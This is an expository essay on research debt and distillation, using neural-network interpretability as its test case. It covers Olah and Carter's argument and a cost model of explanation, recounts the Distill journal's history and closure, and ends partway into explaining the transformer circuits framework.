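# Research Debt and Distillation in Interpretability: Whether Explanation Earns Credit as Research

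## The argument that explaining research is research

Research debt is the extra effort readers must make when researchers publish work without explaining, organising or digesting it well. Distillation reduces that debt by reworking existing research so that other people can understand it more easily. (AI engineers also use "distillation" for training one model on another model's outputs, which is unrelated.) A short essay, Chris Olah and Shan Carter's *Research Debt* (2017), popularised both terms. Olah and Carter argue that distillation is a real research contribution and that the research world fails to treat it as one. Distillers miss out on credit, which here means anything a researcher gains from a piece of work, such as publications, citations, prizes, jobs or money.

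Olah is best known for work on interpretability, the attempt to understand how neural networks work. The field is young and its vocabulary is still disputed, so it is a good place to test the argument in practice.

### Interpretability in brief

A neural network is a long calculation that passes numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an answer. Each layer is made of many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. A training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are good. Engineers can therefore read every number in a network and still not know how it reaches its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies the company's models learn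 as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Interpretability researchers try to close that gap, and one concept they use constantly is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve or a wheel in an image. The simplest hope was that each feature would have its own neuron, and early researchers did find neurons that responded to recognisable visual concepts. But neurons and features do not always match one to one, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts in a brief history of the field. Newer methods train a second network to split the activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The same activations can be split in more than one way, however, and researchers still disagree about what exactly a feature is.

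A circuit is a group of connected parts in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, formally defines a circuit as part of a diagram of the network's whole calculation, where the nodes are components or features and the arrows show information flowing between them. *Zoom In*, an article on networks that recognise images, gives the example of a circuit that combines wheels and windows into a car. In simplified form, the neuron for cars has positive weights on its connections from the neurons for wheels and for windows, so it is most active when both of those are active.

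### Four forms of debt

Olah and Carter compare learning a subject to research level to climbing a mountain. Everyone who reaches the top adds a few stones, so the next climber has further to go. Olah and Carter think much of the climb is avoidable, though people take pride in it. They write, "The climb isn't progress: the climb is a mountain of debt." The debt metaphor comes from programmers, who speak of technical debt when they write software in a way that is quick now but causes trouble later.

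The debt takes four forms in their account:

- Poor exposition: nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea, so each reader has to struggle with it alone.
- Undigested ideas: the idea itself is still rough, and nobody has found the right analogies and language for it.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field gets stuck with its first formalism. Physicists, for example, must call an object with extra electrons negative.
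- Noise: papers arrive in such numbers, and explain themselves so badly, that a researcher cannot filter them. Olah and Carter think experts feel the debt mainly in this form.

A better writer could fix poor exposition, but undigested ideas and bad notation are harder to fix because the public version of the idea is unfinished and someone has to finish it. Sometimes a few people already have a much better version in their heads but don't write it up, partly because no journal would take it.

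The essay's central claim is that good explanations "often involve transforming the idea" rather than just polishing it, and Olah and Carter write that this refinement can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. If that is right, one textbook author cannot clear a field's research debt, because nobody has the energy to rework every idea from scratch, and the field cannot hand the job to people who know less.

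This step is somewhat suspect, because plenty of work, such as keeping a laboratory's computers running, is difficult and useful without being research. The argument depends on the word "transforming". A distiller who produces a new abstraction, or a notation that makes old problems look easy, has given the field something it lacked, which is a fairly ordinary test for a contribution. If the distiller produces only clearer prose, the case for credit has to rest on the time readers save. Olah and Carter make both cases at once, relying on analogy and their own experience without measuring either effect.

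### Who pays for understanding

The argument from time saved at least has some arithmetic behind it. Interpretive labor is the effort needed to get an idea from one mind to another, and the explainer and the audience share it. The explainer's share is done once, but each reader has to repeat the audience's share, so any time saved per reader is multiplied by the number of readers. According to the essay, Olah's blog posts averaged more than 100,000 readers. Saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours in total, which the essay rounds to 30.

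Now suppose that *N* people in a field all try to follow one another's work. Each spends *a* hours explaining their own ideas and *b* hours understanding those of each colleague. The cost per person is then roughly

*a* + *bN*

and the two coefficients pull against each other, since more effort spent on explaining means less effort spent on understanding. As the field grows, *a* stays put and *bN* climbs. At some size people can no longer keep up, and they retreat into specialities. Olah and Carter conclude that the trade between *a* and *b* controls how large a field can get before it fragments.

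They leave the trade itself unspecified. The illustration that follows is an addition to their model and not part of the essay. Let *b* = *k*/*a*, so that doubling the time spent on explaining halves the time each reader needs. The cost per person becomes *a* + *kN*/*a*. Setting its derivative, 1 − *kN*/*a*², to zero gives the cheapest choice, *a* = √(*kN*), at which point people spend exactly as long explaining as reading. With *k* = 4 and *N* = 2,500:

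| Hours each person explains | Time to understand each colleague | Total per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 minutes | 1,010 hours |
| 50 | 4.8 minutes | 250 hours |
| 100 | 2.4 minutes | 200 hours |
| 400 | 36 seconds | 425 hours |

So the total is lowest, at 200 hours, when each person spends 100 hours explaining. It is 1,010 hours if everyone stops after ten, and it rises again if they explain for too long, as the last row shows. The same arithmetic illustrates fragmentation. If each person has 1,000 hours in total, they can keep up with a field of about 2,500 if everybody explains for ten hours, or 4,900 if everybody explains for twenty.

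An author might still stop at ten hours because the time saved by explaining more goes to the readers. Each researcher spends 1,000 of those 1,010 hours reading, and how long the reading takes depends on what other people wrote. An author who spends 100 hours explaining instead of 10 loses 90 hours, while the readers together gain 900. None of that gain comes back to the author, so whatever the rest of the field does, each author does best by explaining only enough to get the paper accepted. When everyone does this, each researcher ends up 810 hours worse off than if everyone had spent 100 hours explaining.

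Suppose credit leads authors to treat an hour saved for a reader as worth some fraction *c* of an hour of their own. They will then choose *a* = √(*ckN*), which is 100 hours if they give readers' time full weight (*c* = 1) and 10 hours if *c* = 0.01.

The numbers illustrate the structure of the problem but don't measure its size. Nobody follows 2,500 colleagues or grasps a research idea in 2.4 minutes, and the formula for *b* was chosen because it is easy to differentiate.

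### Why there are so few distillers

Olah and Carter think the underlying reason so little distillation gets done is that colleagues do not see it as a contribution. They accept that some researchers like their work to look difficult, but do not think this is the main factor. They also reject the idea that researchers dislike explaining. Lots of people want to do it, they write, but good researchers find that it is not worth taking energy away from new results. People who want to distill also have no career path, nowhere to train and few role models.

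Lucy Keer, a programmer with a physics doctorate, recognised the description. Keer wrote in *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) that distillers like to criss-cross the same ground because they love the subject, and that in places that reward only the race to the summit "they tend to disappear quickly". A reader replied that many things are discovered several times and the person who explains them best gets the fame. The reader has a point. Olah admits in a side note that he benefited a great deal from informal support for this kind of work, though he calls it unreliable and hard to build a career on. Perhaps the fairest version of the complaint is that people can get credit for explaining, but it depends too much on luck.

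In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) makes nearly the same diagnosis as Olah and Carter did eight years earlier. The paper points out that the usual measures, such as the h-index (a score based on a researcher's citation counts), suit conventional papers but do not capture interactive articles and notebooks, and that busy academics avoid work that does not advance their careers. Olah and Carter's remedy was a journal, Distill, but in 2021 its editors abandoned the theory that a journal would bring explainers credit.

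### Thurston's two fields

William Thurston made an older and better-documented version of this complaint in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993), which the essay cites. He argued that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics, not by proving theorems, so a system that awards "theorem-credits" rewards the wrong thing. He pointed to the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians had proved with a massive computer calculation. He thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubt about the result.

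Thurston supported this with two episodes from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, a topic in geometry, and quickly proved a string of dramatic theorems. He published the most important of them in what he later called a "conventional, formidable mathematician's style", which assumed background that few readers had. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising their students to avoid it because Thurston was cleaning it out. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought interesting questions remained, and that people left because the entry barrier was high and newcomers could see little credit left to win.

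He took a different approach with three-dimensional manifolds. He wrote up his course notes, tried to convey how he actually thought, and posted instalments to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars formed around the notes, and participants told him the notes were beautiful but that they had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section. When he gave talks, he found that some parts of a proof took two minutes to convey to topologists and an hour to convey to analysts, and that the reverse was true of other parts. In the cost model, *b* differs from reader to reader. He held back many of the theorems he could have published, other people proved them, and the field thrived.

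Thurston's experience is a useful natural experiment, but it has two flaws. He is describing his own career, and two things changed at once: he explained more, and he left more theorems for others to claim. Leaving the theorems might have been enough to draw people into the field without the extra explanation. Thurston also says that working this way did not maximise his credits and that he could do it because his reputation was secure, which supports Olah and Carter's diagnosis.

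Admirers tend to quote the essay without mentioning that Thurston was defending himself in it. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), he was answering the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the mathematician Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, and the proof in question never appeared in full. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his account of understanding but thought he had avoided what they saw as the real issue, whether readers can rely on the published record. The objection also applies to distillation, because people in a field can understand one another and still be wrong.

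### The 2008 statement

Fifteen years after Thurston, ten theoretical computer scientists made a narrower complaint about STOC and FOCS, the conferences where their field publishes its most prestigious work. Scott Aaronson, one of the ten, posted their *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory* on his blog in March 2008. The statement objected to program committees that gave most weight to technical difficulty and treated simplicity as a drawback. It used "conceptual contribution" to mean something an author can convey briefly, with little notation, that still changes how people see a subject.

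Their best observation is that once people have absorbed a concept, it seems obvious because it has become part of how they think, so reviewers forget that it was ever missing. The ten signatories suggested asking such reviewers, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" Explanations have the same problem, perhaps more severely. A really good one leaves readers feeling that the subject was never hard, which gives the writer little evidence to show a hiring committee.

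Readers left more than a hundred comments on Aaronson's blog, and the critics among them raised reasonable objections. An anonymous commenter noted that reviewers can usually agree that a difficult proof contains something non-trivial, but doubted that they would agree about which concepts matter. Another, Kirk, said that predicting a paper's influence on economists or physicists was outside the committees' expertise. The mathematician Gil Kalai approved of the high bar for claimed conceptual breakthroughs, and added that good ideas can prevail without appearing at either conference. Anyone who wants institutions to reward distillation faces the same problem, since somebody has to judge which distillations are good, and it is easier to see that work is difficult than that it is insightful.

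The statement only partly supports Olah and Carter, because its signatories were defending new concepts and did not ask for credit for explaining old ones.

### What citation patterns can show

All the evidence so far is testimony. For quantitative evidence, defenders of the argument can cite *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to study what happens when a field publishes many papers.

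Chu and Evans argue that the most-cited papers in a field become harder to displace as the field publishes more each year. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations and the less-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the less-cited half a little over 20%. The correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. The share of papers that are disruptive, measured by whether later authors cite a paper in place of its predecessors, is 49% in a field of 1,000 papers a year and 13% in a field of 100,000.

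Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, overloaded readers and reviewers stop weighing each new idea on its merits and place it by reference to famous papers. Second, when new ideas arrive too fast, they compete for attention and none spreads. The first mechanism sounds much like noise, the form of debt that Olah and Carter think experts feel most. Established scholars change their habits too, which fits this reading. In Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, the same author becomes about 2% more likely to cite the most-cited papers when the field is ten times larger.

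Chu and Evans count citations and do not measure how well papers explain their ideas, so their data cannot show that clearer papers would make the canon easier to change. They also cannot rule out that fields simply settle as they age, although field size still predicts a more stable citation ranking after they control for calendar year. Ten times as many papers has about the same effect as fifteen years of maturing. Their suggested remedies include a clearer hierarchy of journals and promotion rules that favour fewer, deeper papers, but not distillation. A popular explainer could even make citations more concentrated if later authors cite only that.

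### Three objections

Most ideas do not warrant a hundred hours of polishing. Ward Cunningham, the programmer who coined the debt metaphor, wrote that "a little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly" (quoted in *Teaching Theorizing in Software Engineering Research*, 2024). Olah and Carter agree that young ideas naturally go through a stage of debt, but they complain that researchers stop there. For many ideas, stopping there is correct. In the illustration above, the best amount of explaining is 100 hours for a paper with 2,500 readers, but only √(4 × 25), or ten, hours for a paper with 25 readers.

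Authors seldom know in advance which kind they have written. A sensible rule would be to wait, and to explain an idea thoroughly once other people start to build on it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) makes a similar point about research done with AI, where an unchecked idea does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional but becomes a liability when the next claim depends on it. However, by the time an idea has proved its worth, its author has usually moved on. Whether explanation earns credit then matters more, because the explaining falls to somebody who cannot claim the discovery.

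Clarity can also do harm. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people treat the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop thinking, so anything that produces the feeling without the understanding will end an inquiry before anyone finds the flaws. His examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic scores, and he allows that long-term scientific work may follow different rules. Still, if a beautiful explainer had convinced everyone in interpretability early on that each neuron stands for one feature, researchers might have taken longer to look for a better account.

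Thurston held the opposite view about proofs, that readers spot flaws more easily when mathematicians write clearly and simply. Both men can be right, because a clear proof lays out steps that a reader can check, while a clear analogy may offer nothing to check. In 2009 Brent Yorgey parodied bad tutorials on monads, a notoriously abstract programming concept, by comparing monads to burritos. Yorgey's *Monads are not like burritos* (2025) explains that the comparison was a joke, because people had begun to recommend it in earnest. The comparison suggests that a monad always contains a value that can be unwrapped, which is false for many monads. So the objection applies mainly to explanations that leave out the working.

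The remaining objection is Yorgey's original point that people build intuition by struggling with concrete examples, and that reading someone else's insight can't replace that struggle. Education research gives him some support. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found that students learned more when they tried problems before the lesson than when the lesson came first. The effect was moderate, at 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.20 to 0.51). The fear that fluent AI-written explanations remove useful difficulty rests on the same reasoning.

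But both groups of students got the lesson. The comparison was about order, so it doesn't justify leaving people without an explanation. Difficulty alone doesn't help either. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues of 25 articles with 3,135 participants, in which hard-to-read type did not improve recall. Obscure notation is probably more like a hard-to-read typeface than a useful exercise, though these experiments did not test working researchers on research papers.

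The objection does show that reading time has a minimum. Suppose every idea takes each reader 12 minutes of thought that no explanation can remove. In the illustration, this adds 500 hours to the combined total, so the best case rises from 200 hours to 700 and the ten-hour case from 1,010 to 1,510. The best amount of explaining is still 100 hours, and it saves as many hours as before, but the saving is a smaller proportion of the total.

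### Four questions

Olah and Carter wrote before interpretability had much of a record. The field now has explanatory papers, guides, reviews and a defunct journal, and the same four questions apply to each. What was hard to understand beforehand? (If nothing was, there was no research debt.) What resources did the explanation take, and who provided them? What credit did the explainer get? Which concepts did other researchers go on to use in their own work? The last question bears most directly on the claim that explaining is research, because later use of a concept is the best sign that the explainer transformed the idea rather than just tidying it.

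## The journal Distill and its prize, 2016–2021

Distill was an online machine-learning journal that published its first articles in September 2016 and its last in September 2021. Olah and Carter founded it while they worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. It was their response to the problem in their essay, that explanations earned no credit because they didn't count as papers. A peer-reviewed journal could give explanations that status.

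### Making explanations count as papers

Readers had opened the articles on Olah's blog more than two million times, and university courses around the world used some of them. Yet Olah (2017) wrote that this work often "felt illegitimate in some way" next to original research. He also thought blogs were bad for collaboration because the blog's owner gets most of the credit.

Carter and Olah (2017) announced *Distill* on Google's research blog on 20 March 2017, along with a prize and a set of tools for building interactive articles. They wrote that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences, but none dedicated to this kind of work, and that the traditional ones could not publish interactive diagrams. Some researchers got round this by writing conventional papers about their unconventional work. The editors called these "proxy papers" on the journal's home page, *Machine Learning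 Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, and complained that writing them multiplied the effort.

The new journal was small but had prominent backers. The AI company OpenAI pledged its support, with Andrej Karpathy joining the steering committee and Greg Brockman helping to fund the prize (Brockman and Karpathy 2017, *Distill*). DeepMind, one of Google's AI laboratories, announced the same day that it was also sponsoring the prize and supplying another committee member (Mohamed and King 2017, *Distill*). A third member explained how the journal's articles were supposed to earn credit (Nielsen 2017, *Distill*). Distill had a serial number and used the standard permanent identifiers for papers, so its articles would appear in Google Scholar and collect citations like any others.

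### Scope and review

The Distill submission guidelines invited new research, explanations and reviews of existing research, essays, and less conventional work such as datasets and tools. Every article had to advance the research community's discussion, communicate outstandingly well and be honest about its weaknesses. Reviewers scored articles from one to five on a worksheet. One score was for the impact of an article's diagrams and "tools for thought", which included new abstractions, better notation and analogies. The editors were therefore asking reviewers to judge whether an author had transformed an idea, separately from whether the prose was clear. Critics of the 2008 statement had doubted that reviewers could agree on such things, but the worksheet at least let reviewers record their disagreements on a common form.

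Distill reviewed submissions on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. An editor first took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was suitable, and outside reviewers then spent roughly one to three months on it. Distill published the reviews with the article, and readers could still raise problems afterwards.

Distill warned authors in its guidelines that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate. Sam Greydanus (2020) described writing *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, which explained how a learning program can estimate the value of a situation by combining its past experiences. He reread a textbook, watched a lecture course and had to delete everything and start again a couple of times. He said that drafting and review each take about twice as long as for a conference paper. He still recommended the experience,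 because the editors spent a lot of time teaching him how to do it.

Distill also refused articles that were substantially similar to work already published elsewhere. The editors thought people would otherwise see the journal as a place for blog posts accompanying the real paper. The rule was probably necessary for the journal's standing, but it made publishing there less attractive to authors, who could not use nearly the same text for both a conference paper and a Distill article.

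### What it published

ML Anthology's *Distill 2016* lists four papers, and the index's lists for 2017 through 2021 bring the total to 43. Two of these are cover pages for collections of articles, which leaves 41. The split below relies mainly on the one-line descriptions in the Distill archive, which cover nearly every article or the collection it belongs to. Several articles could go in either of the first two categories.

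| Year | Articles | Explanations and reviews of known ideas | New results or methods | Essays and discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2017 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 2021 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 13 | 23 | 5 |

Distill was founded to publish explanations, but it devoted less than a third of its space to them. In its last two years, only 4 of its 21 articles were explanations. Much of that shift comes from two "threads", collections of short articles each on a single research topic, which supplied 13 of the 21.

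About 18 of the 41 articles concern interpretability. *Feature Visualization* (2017) examined how image-recognition networks build up a representation of a picture, and *Activation Atlas* (2019) used millions of activations to map the features that one such network had learned. The nine articles of the Circuits thread, which gave the field its current sense of "circuit", examined a single vision network in detail. Nearly all 18 presented new findings or methods. They were unusually well explained, but their authors were mostly explaining their own discoveries, so any credit the articles earned is weak evidence of how much credit researchers get for explaining other people's work.

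The best evidence for Olah and Carter's claim that explaining transforms ideas comes from outside interpretability. Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) explains momentum, a standard way to speed up training by carrying part of each adjustment into the next. Distill's editors reported in an update on the journal's first year (2018) that Goh had found gaps in his own thinking while building an interactive diagram. Momentum flattened the problem's eigenvalues, the numbers that describe how sharply it curves in different directions, in ways he had not expected. This is only one example, and the editors were praising their own journal, but learning something new about a familiar method while explaining it is research by most definitions.

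By that August 2018 update, Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million unique readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to papers that people will cite. Still, authors were clearly getting some credit through citations, the usual measure.

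### The prize

The Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning was meant to reward explanations wherever they appeared. According to the Distill prize page, it had an endowment of $125,000, enough for twelve awards of about $10,000. Awards would be given each year from 2018, with decisions by the end of February. Nobody could nominate themselves, and publication in the journal gave no advantage. Olah contributed $25,000 of his own money. The other funders were Brockman, DeepMind, the Google engineer Jeff Dean and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also agreed to run the prize.

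Open Philanthropy estimated in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, a note on its $25,000 grant, that there was a 60% chance the prize would be run equally well without its money, a 30% chance it would be run less well and a 10% chance it would not happen. The prize instead ran into trouble at the judging stage. It attracted 59 submissions, but in August 2018 the editors reported that they had not yet given any awards. They blamed their own perfectionism and the lack of a good way to evaluate some entries, which were whole lecture series with many hours of material. They set a new target of Thanksgiving 2018.

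There seems to be no public record that anyone won the prize. Neither the prize page nor Open Philanthropy's page about the grant lists any winners, and no announcement has come to light elsewhere. It is also unclear what happened to the money. The journal's home page still advertises the $10,000 prizes, though it also carries a notice that Distill is on indefinite hiatus.

Distill apparently never awarded the prize, so it would be unfair to treat it as proof that prizes for explanation can't work. It does show that judging explanations takes a lot of time, because a panel comparing a ten-hour lecture course with an interactive article has to go through both.

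### "Google Distill"

The sharpest public criticism came in June 2018, fifteen months after the launch. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), the publishing executive Kent Anderson questioned Distill's independence from Google, which owned its web address and employed its editors, and said it was tempting to dismiss it as "a corporate vanity journal". He counted 26 authors across ten articles, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 had been editors of Distill. He also noted that the prize was overdue, and wondered how it could work with so many editors among the authors.

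Anderson reached 12 editors by counting a name each time it appeared on an article. He counted Olah six times, Carter five times and Arvind Satyanarayan once, and Satyanarayan became an editor only after his article came out. Counting by article makes the overlap look worse, though, because seven of the first ten had Olah or Carter among their authors. The writer Stephen Downes replied that the blog Anderson wrote for largely advocated for publishing companies, and that people already took Distill seriously without the management layer Anderson recommended. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the complaint about editors publishing themselves.

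Anderson emailed the editors and an adviser and got no answer. In their August 2018 update, the closest thing to a reply, the editors acknowledged that people in their small community often knew each other. They promised a better system for appointing independent "acting editors" when there was a conflict of interest, and expected the problem to shrink as the team grew. The problem did shrink in 2019, when Olah was an author on two of eight articles. Then the Circuits thread began, and he was an author on 11 of the 21 articles in 2020 and 2021. In total, he was an author on 20 of the journal's 41 articles.

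### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break that they said might become permanent, and it did. Articles already under review could still be published. The last two, both introductions to graph neural networks, were the kind of explanation Distill had set out to publish. The editors explained their reasons for the break with unusual frankness in their Distill hiatus statement.

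The editors first gave up the theory behind the journal, that publishing in Distill would make institutions take unconventional articles more seriously. They now thought it made little difference at most institutions, because more liberal ones would respect a good article wherever it appeared and more conservative ones would not take it more seriously for being in Distill. The editors were well placed to hear how their authors fared, but they gave no figures or examples. Distill may also have been too small to change anyone's mind, since a hiring committee could easily have overlooked a journal that published about eight articles a year.

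They also no longer believed that the lack of a venue held authors back. The main bottleneck, they wrote, was the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skills it required. Oderinwale says each article needs three specialists: a visualisation expert, a web developer and someone who knows the subject. Olah, who was already good at this work, had reported in 2017 that most of his blog posts took between 50 and 200 hours.

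The editors had tried to fill the skills gap themselves. They spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams, writing and structure, and in 2018 they estimated that this kind of mentoring took 20 to 80 hours per article. The work could save readers more time than it took. If an article saves each reader 30 minutes, 100 readers save 50 hours, which equals the editing time. With another 100 hours of the author's time included, it takes 300 readers, and Distill told authors that its articles reached tens of thousands.

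Most readers presumably skimmed. In 2018 the editors said that, for some articles, about 3% of readers opened the attached notebooks, which let them rerun the experiments. If only 3% of 20,000 readers, or 600 people, studied an article closely, each would need to save 15 minutes to make up the 150 hours. Nobody measured how much time Distill saved readers, but the saving per reader would have to be very small for the work to take more time than it saved.

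Volunteer editors mentored authors on top of their normal jobs. Mentoring also conflicted with their editorial duties, because an editor who had championed an author for months still had to accept or reject the article. Sometimes the advice came too late to change the article's foundations. Distill dropped its official mentoring policy in 2018 for these reasons, but in 2021 the editors wrote that each article still took significant work.

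The appearance of favouritism added to the editors' difficulties. An editor who spends tens of hours on an article has arguably earned co-authorship, and some authors offered it. Accepting would have rewarded the editor's work, but it would also have created a conflict of interest and given critics another example of apparent favouritism. The editors kept several of their own articles out of the journal, although they thought readers would have found them valuable. They concluded that the journal's structure might not be a very good one if it made a public good look like corruption.

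Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals and standards that nobody could meet, and said they had never settled how much they owed authors. As they tired, reviews slowed until Distill was much like the ordinary journals they had hoped to improve on. They worried that by running Distill half-heartedly they were taking up space that somebody else might use better. They considered handing the journal over but decided that its value lay in an idiosyncratic vision, which they preferred to preserve.

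The statement says little about money, which seems strange given that Distill's editors were unpaid and its backers included some of the richest organisations in AI. Fifty hours of help for every article in 2020 would have totalled 550 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work. Rejected submissions would have added to that, but one paid editor could probably have handled most of it.

### What is left of the 2017 diagnosis

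Distill's closure counts heavily against Olah and Carter's remedy. A respectable venue, famous supporters and good citation figures weren't enough to produce many explanations. The closure also suggests that their diagnosis was too broad. If some institutions will reward a good explanation on a personal website, then at least some colleagues see explaining as a contribution.

Other parts of Olah and Carter's diagnosis hold up. They complained that conservative institutions were unmoved by good explanations, and those institutions remain so. The shortage of people with the right skills also fits their essay, which said that distillers have nowhere to train.

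It is hard to tell whether the main obstacle is effort or credit, because people will put up with a lot of effort for a large enough reward. In 2017 Olah and Carter blamed the lack of recognition, and in 2021 the editors blamed the effort. A Distill article took about twice as long as a conference paper and, at conservative institutions, could earn less credit. Nobody found out what researchers would do if an article took just as long but counted for twice as much, though the prize might have given some indication.

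### Self-publication

The editors recommended that most authors self-publish, either on one-off websites or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv" (arXiv is a free public archive where many physicists and machine-learning researchers post their papers). A one-off website would provide neutral ground, since the article would not appear on one author's blog. David Ha and his collaborators had already published this way using Distill's free template.

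The editors also argued that formal review protects hardly anyone from error, because most papers interest only a handful of specialists, the same people journals ask for reviews. They thought reviewers should concentrate on important and controversial papers. Distill had tried something like this in 2019, when it published six comments on a much-debated paper about adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network. The editors learned from such discussions that reviewers will put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when they think a review matters and others will see it as a contribution. They also argued that informal feedback from colleagues is often faster and more useful than formal review, because the author has a reason to organise it quickly and the colleague is trying to help someone they know.

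Self-publishing works best for people who already have helpful colleagues. Greydanus learned to write a Distill article from the journal's editors, and a newcomer who self-publishes gets no such teaching. Greydanus nonetheless helped to draft the hiatus statement, so he did not think this was a reason to keep the journal going. Self-published work also faces the original problem of getting credit as research. Oderinwale points out that Google Scholar favours PDFs from journals, and that registering permanent identifiers involves fees and upkeep that an individual may not manage.

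Self-publication went very well for one group of authors. In 2021 *ML Research links*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reported that many of the people behind the Circuits thread had joined Anthropic, then a new company with $124 million in funding, and expressed hope that they would keep publishing in Distill. That December they launched their own site, Transformer Circuits Thread, which names the Distill thread as its predecessor and has published exercises, rough video talks and notes on tools alongside its papers. These researchers had salaries, engineers and an established audience. Authors without those advantages had lost the editors who used to help them. Distill still had no successor when Oderinwale looked back in April 2025.

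## "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits": a known architecture described anew

The Transformer Circuits Thread opened in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In it, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the equations of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in an equivalent form that is easier to reason about. They then used this form to work out how some very small models make their predictions.

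*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a project Olah led, is a good test of the claim in *Research Debt* that better notation is a contribution. Researchers had been using transformers since 2017, so the equations were already known. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their main conceptual points that they "don't intend to claim that any of these points are necessarily novel". Whatever other researchers gained from the paper must therefore have come from the redescription or from what it helped the team find.

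### The usual description

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A table called the embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on each token's vector separately. Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it coming next.

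Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far and converts the results into percentages, which make up the attention pattern and serve as weights for averaging the values. The layer joins the averages from all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix.

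This description is efficient to compute, because a few large multiplications run faster than many small ones, but it hides what each head does. A key has meaning only in combination with a query, and the last step seems to blend all the heads together. This is an example of bad abstractions and notation, one of Olah and Carter's four forms of research debt. It arose without anyone making a mistake, because people were trying to understand transformers with a formalism designed for running them.

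### Rewriting the equations

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues started from this fact. They call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Many researchers called these vectors "embeddings", which suggests that each one describes only its own token, but the team thought the vectors often carried information about other tokens too.

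Because the stream only sums what layers write to it, multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. The paper calls these products virtual weights. Viewing the stream as a channel also shows that its space is scarce. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have already written to the stream for each of its dimensions. The team found hints that some neurons and heads free up space by deleting what earlier layers wrote.

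The next step was to cut the large output matrix into one block per head. Joining the heads' results and multiplying by the whole matrix turns out to be the same as multiplying each result by its own block and adding up the answers. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, and researchers can study them one at a time. Inside a head, the query and key matrices only matter as a product, and so do the value and output matrices, which reduces four matrices to two:

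- The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head looks, that is, how strongly each token attends to each earlier one.
- The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to, and how that affects the result.

If *x*ⱼ is the residual stream at token *j*, a head adds the following to the stream at token *i*:

Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ · *OV* · *x*ⱼ

The attention percentages *A*ᵢⱼ come from the scores *x*ᵢᵀ · *QK* · *x*ⱼ, so the QK matrix appears only in the percentages and the OV matrix only in what the head copies. Two later tokens that attend equally to the same earlier token therefore receive the same information from it.

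Elhage and colleagues call implementing a model this way "horribly inefficient". In the paper's typical small model, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with 64. The separate query and key matrices for one head together hold about 98,000 numbers, while their product holds about 590,000. The most readable form of a computation is not necessarily the fastest, which may help explain why engineers had not already adopted this one.

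### Counting the paths

To keep the mathematics simple, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. If the attention patterns stay fixed, such a model only adds and multiplies, so one can multiply out its layers like brackets in school algebra, a method they call path expansion.

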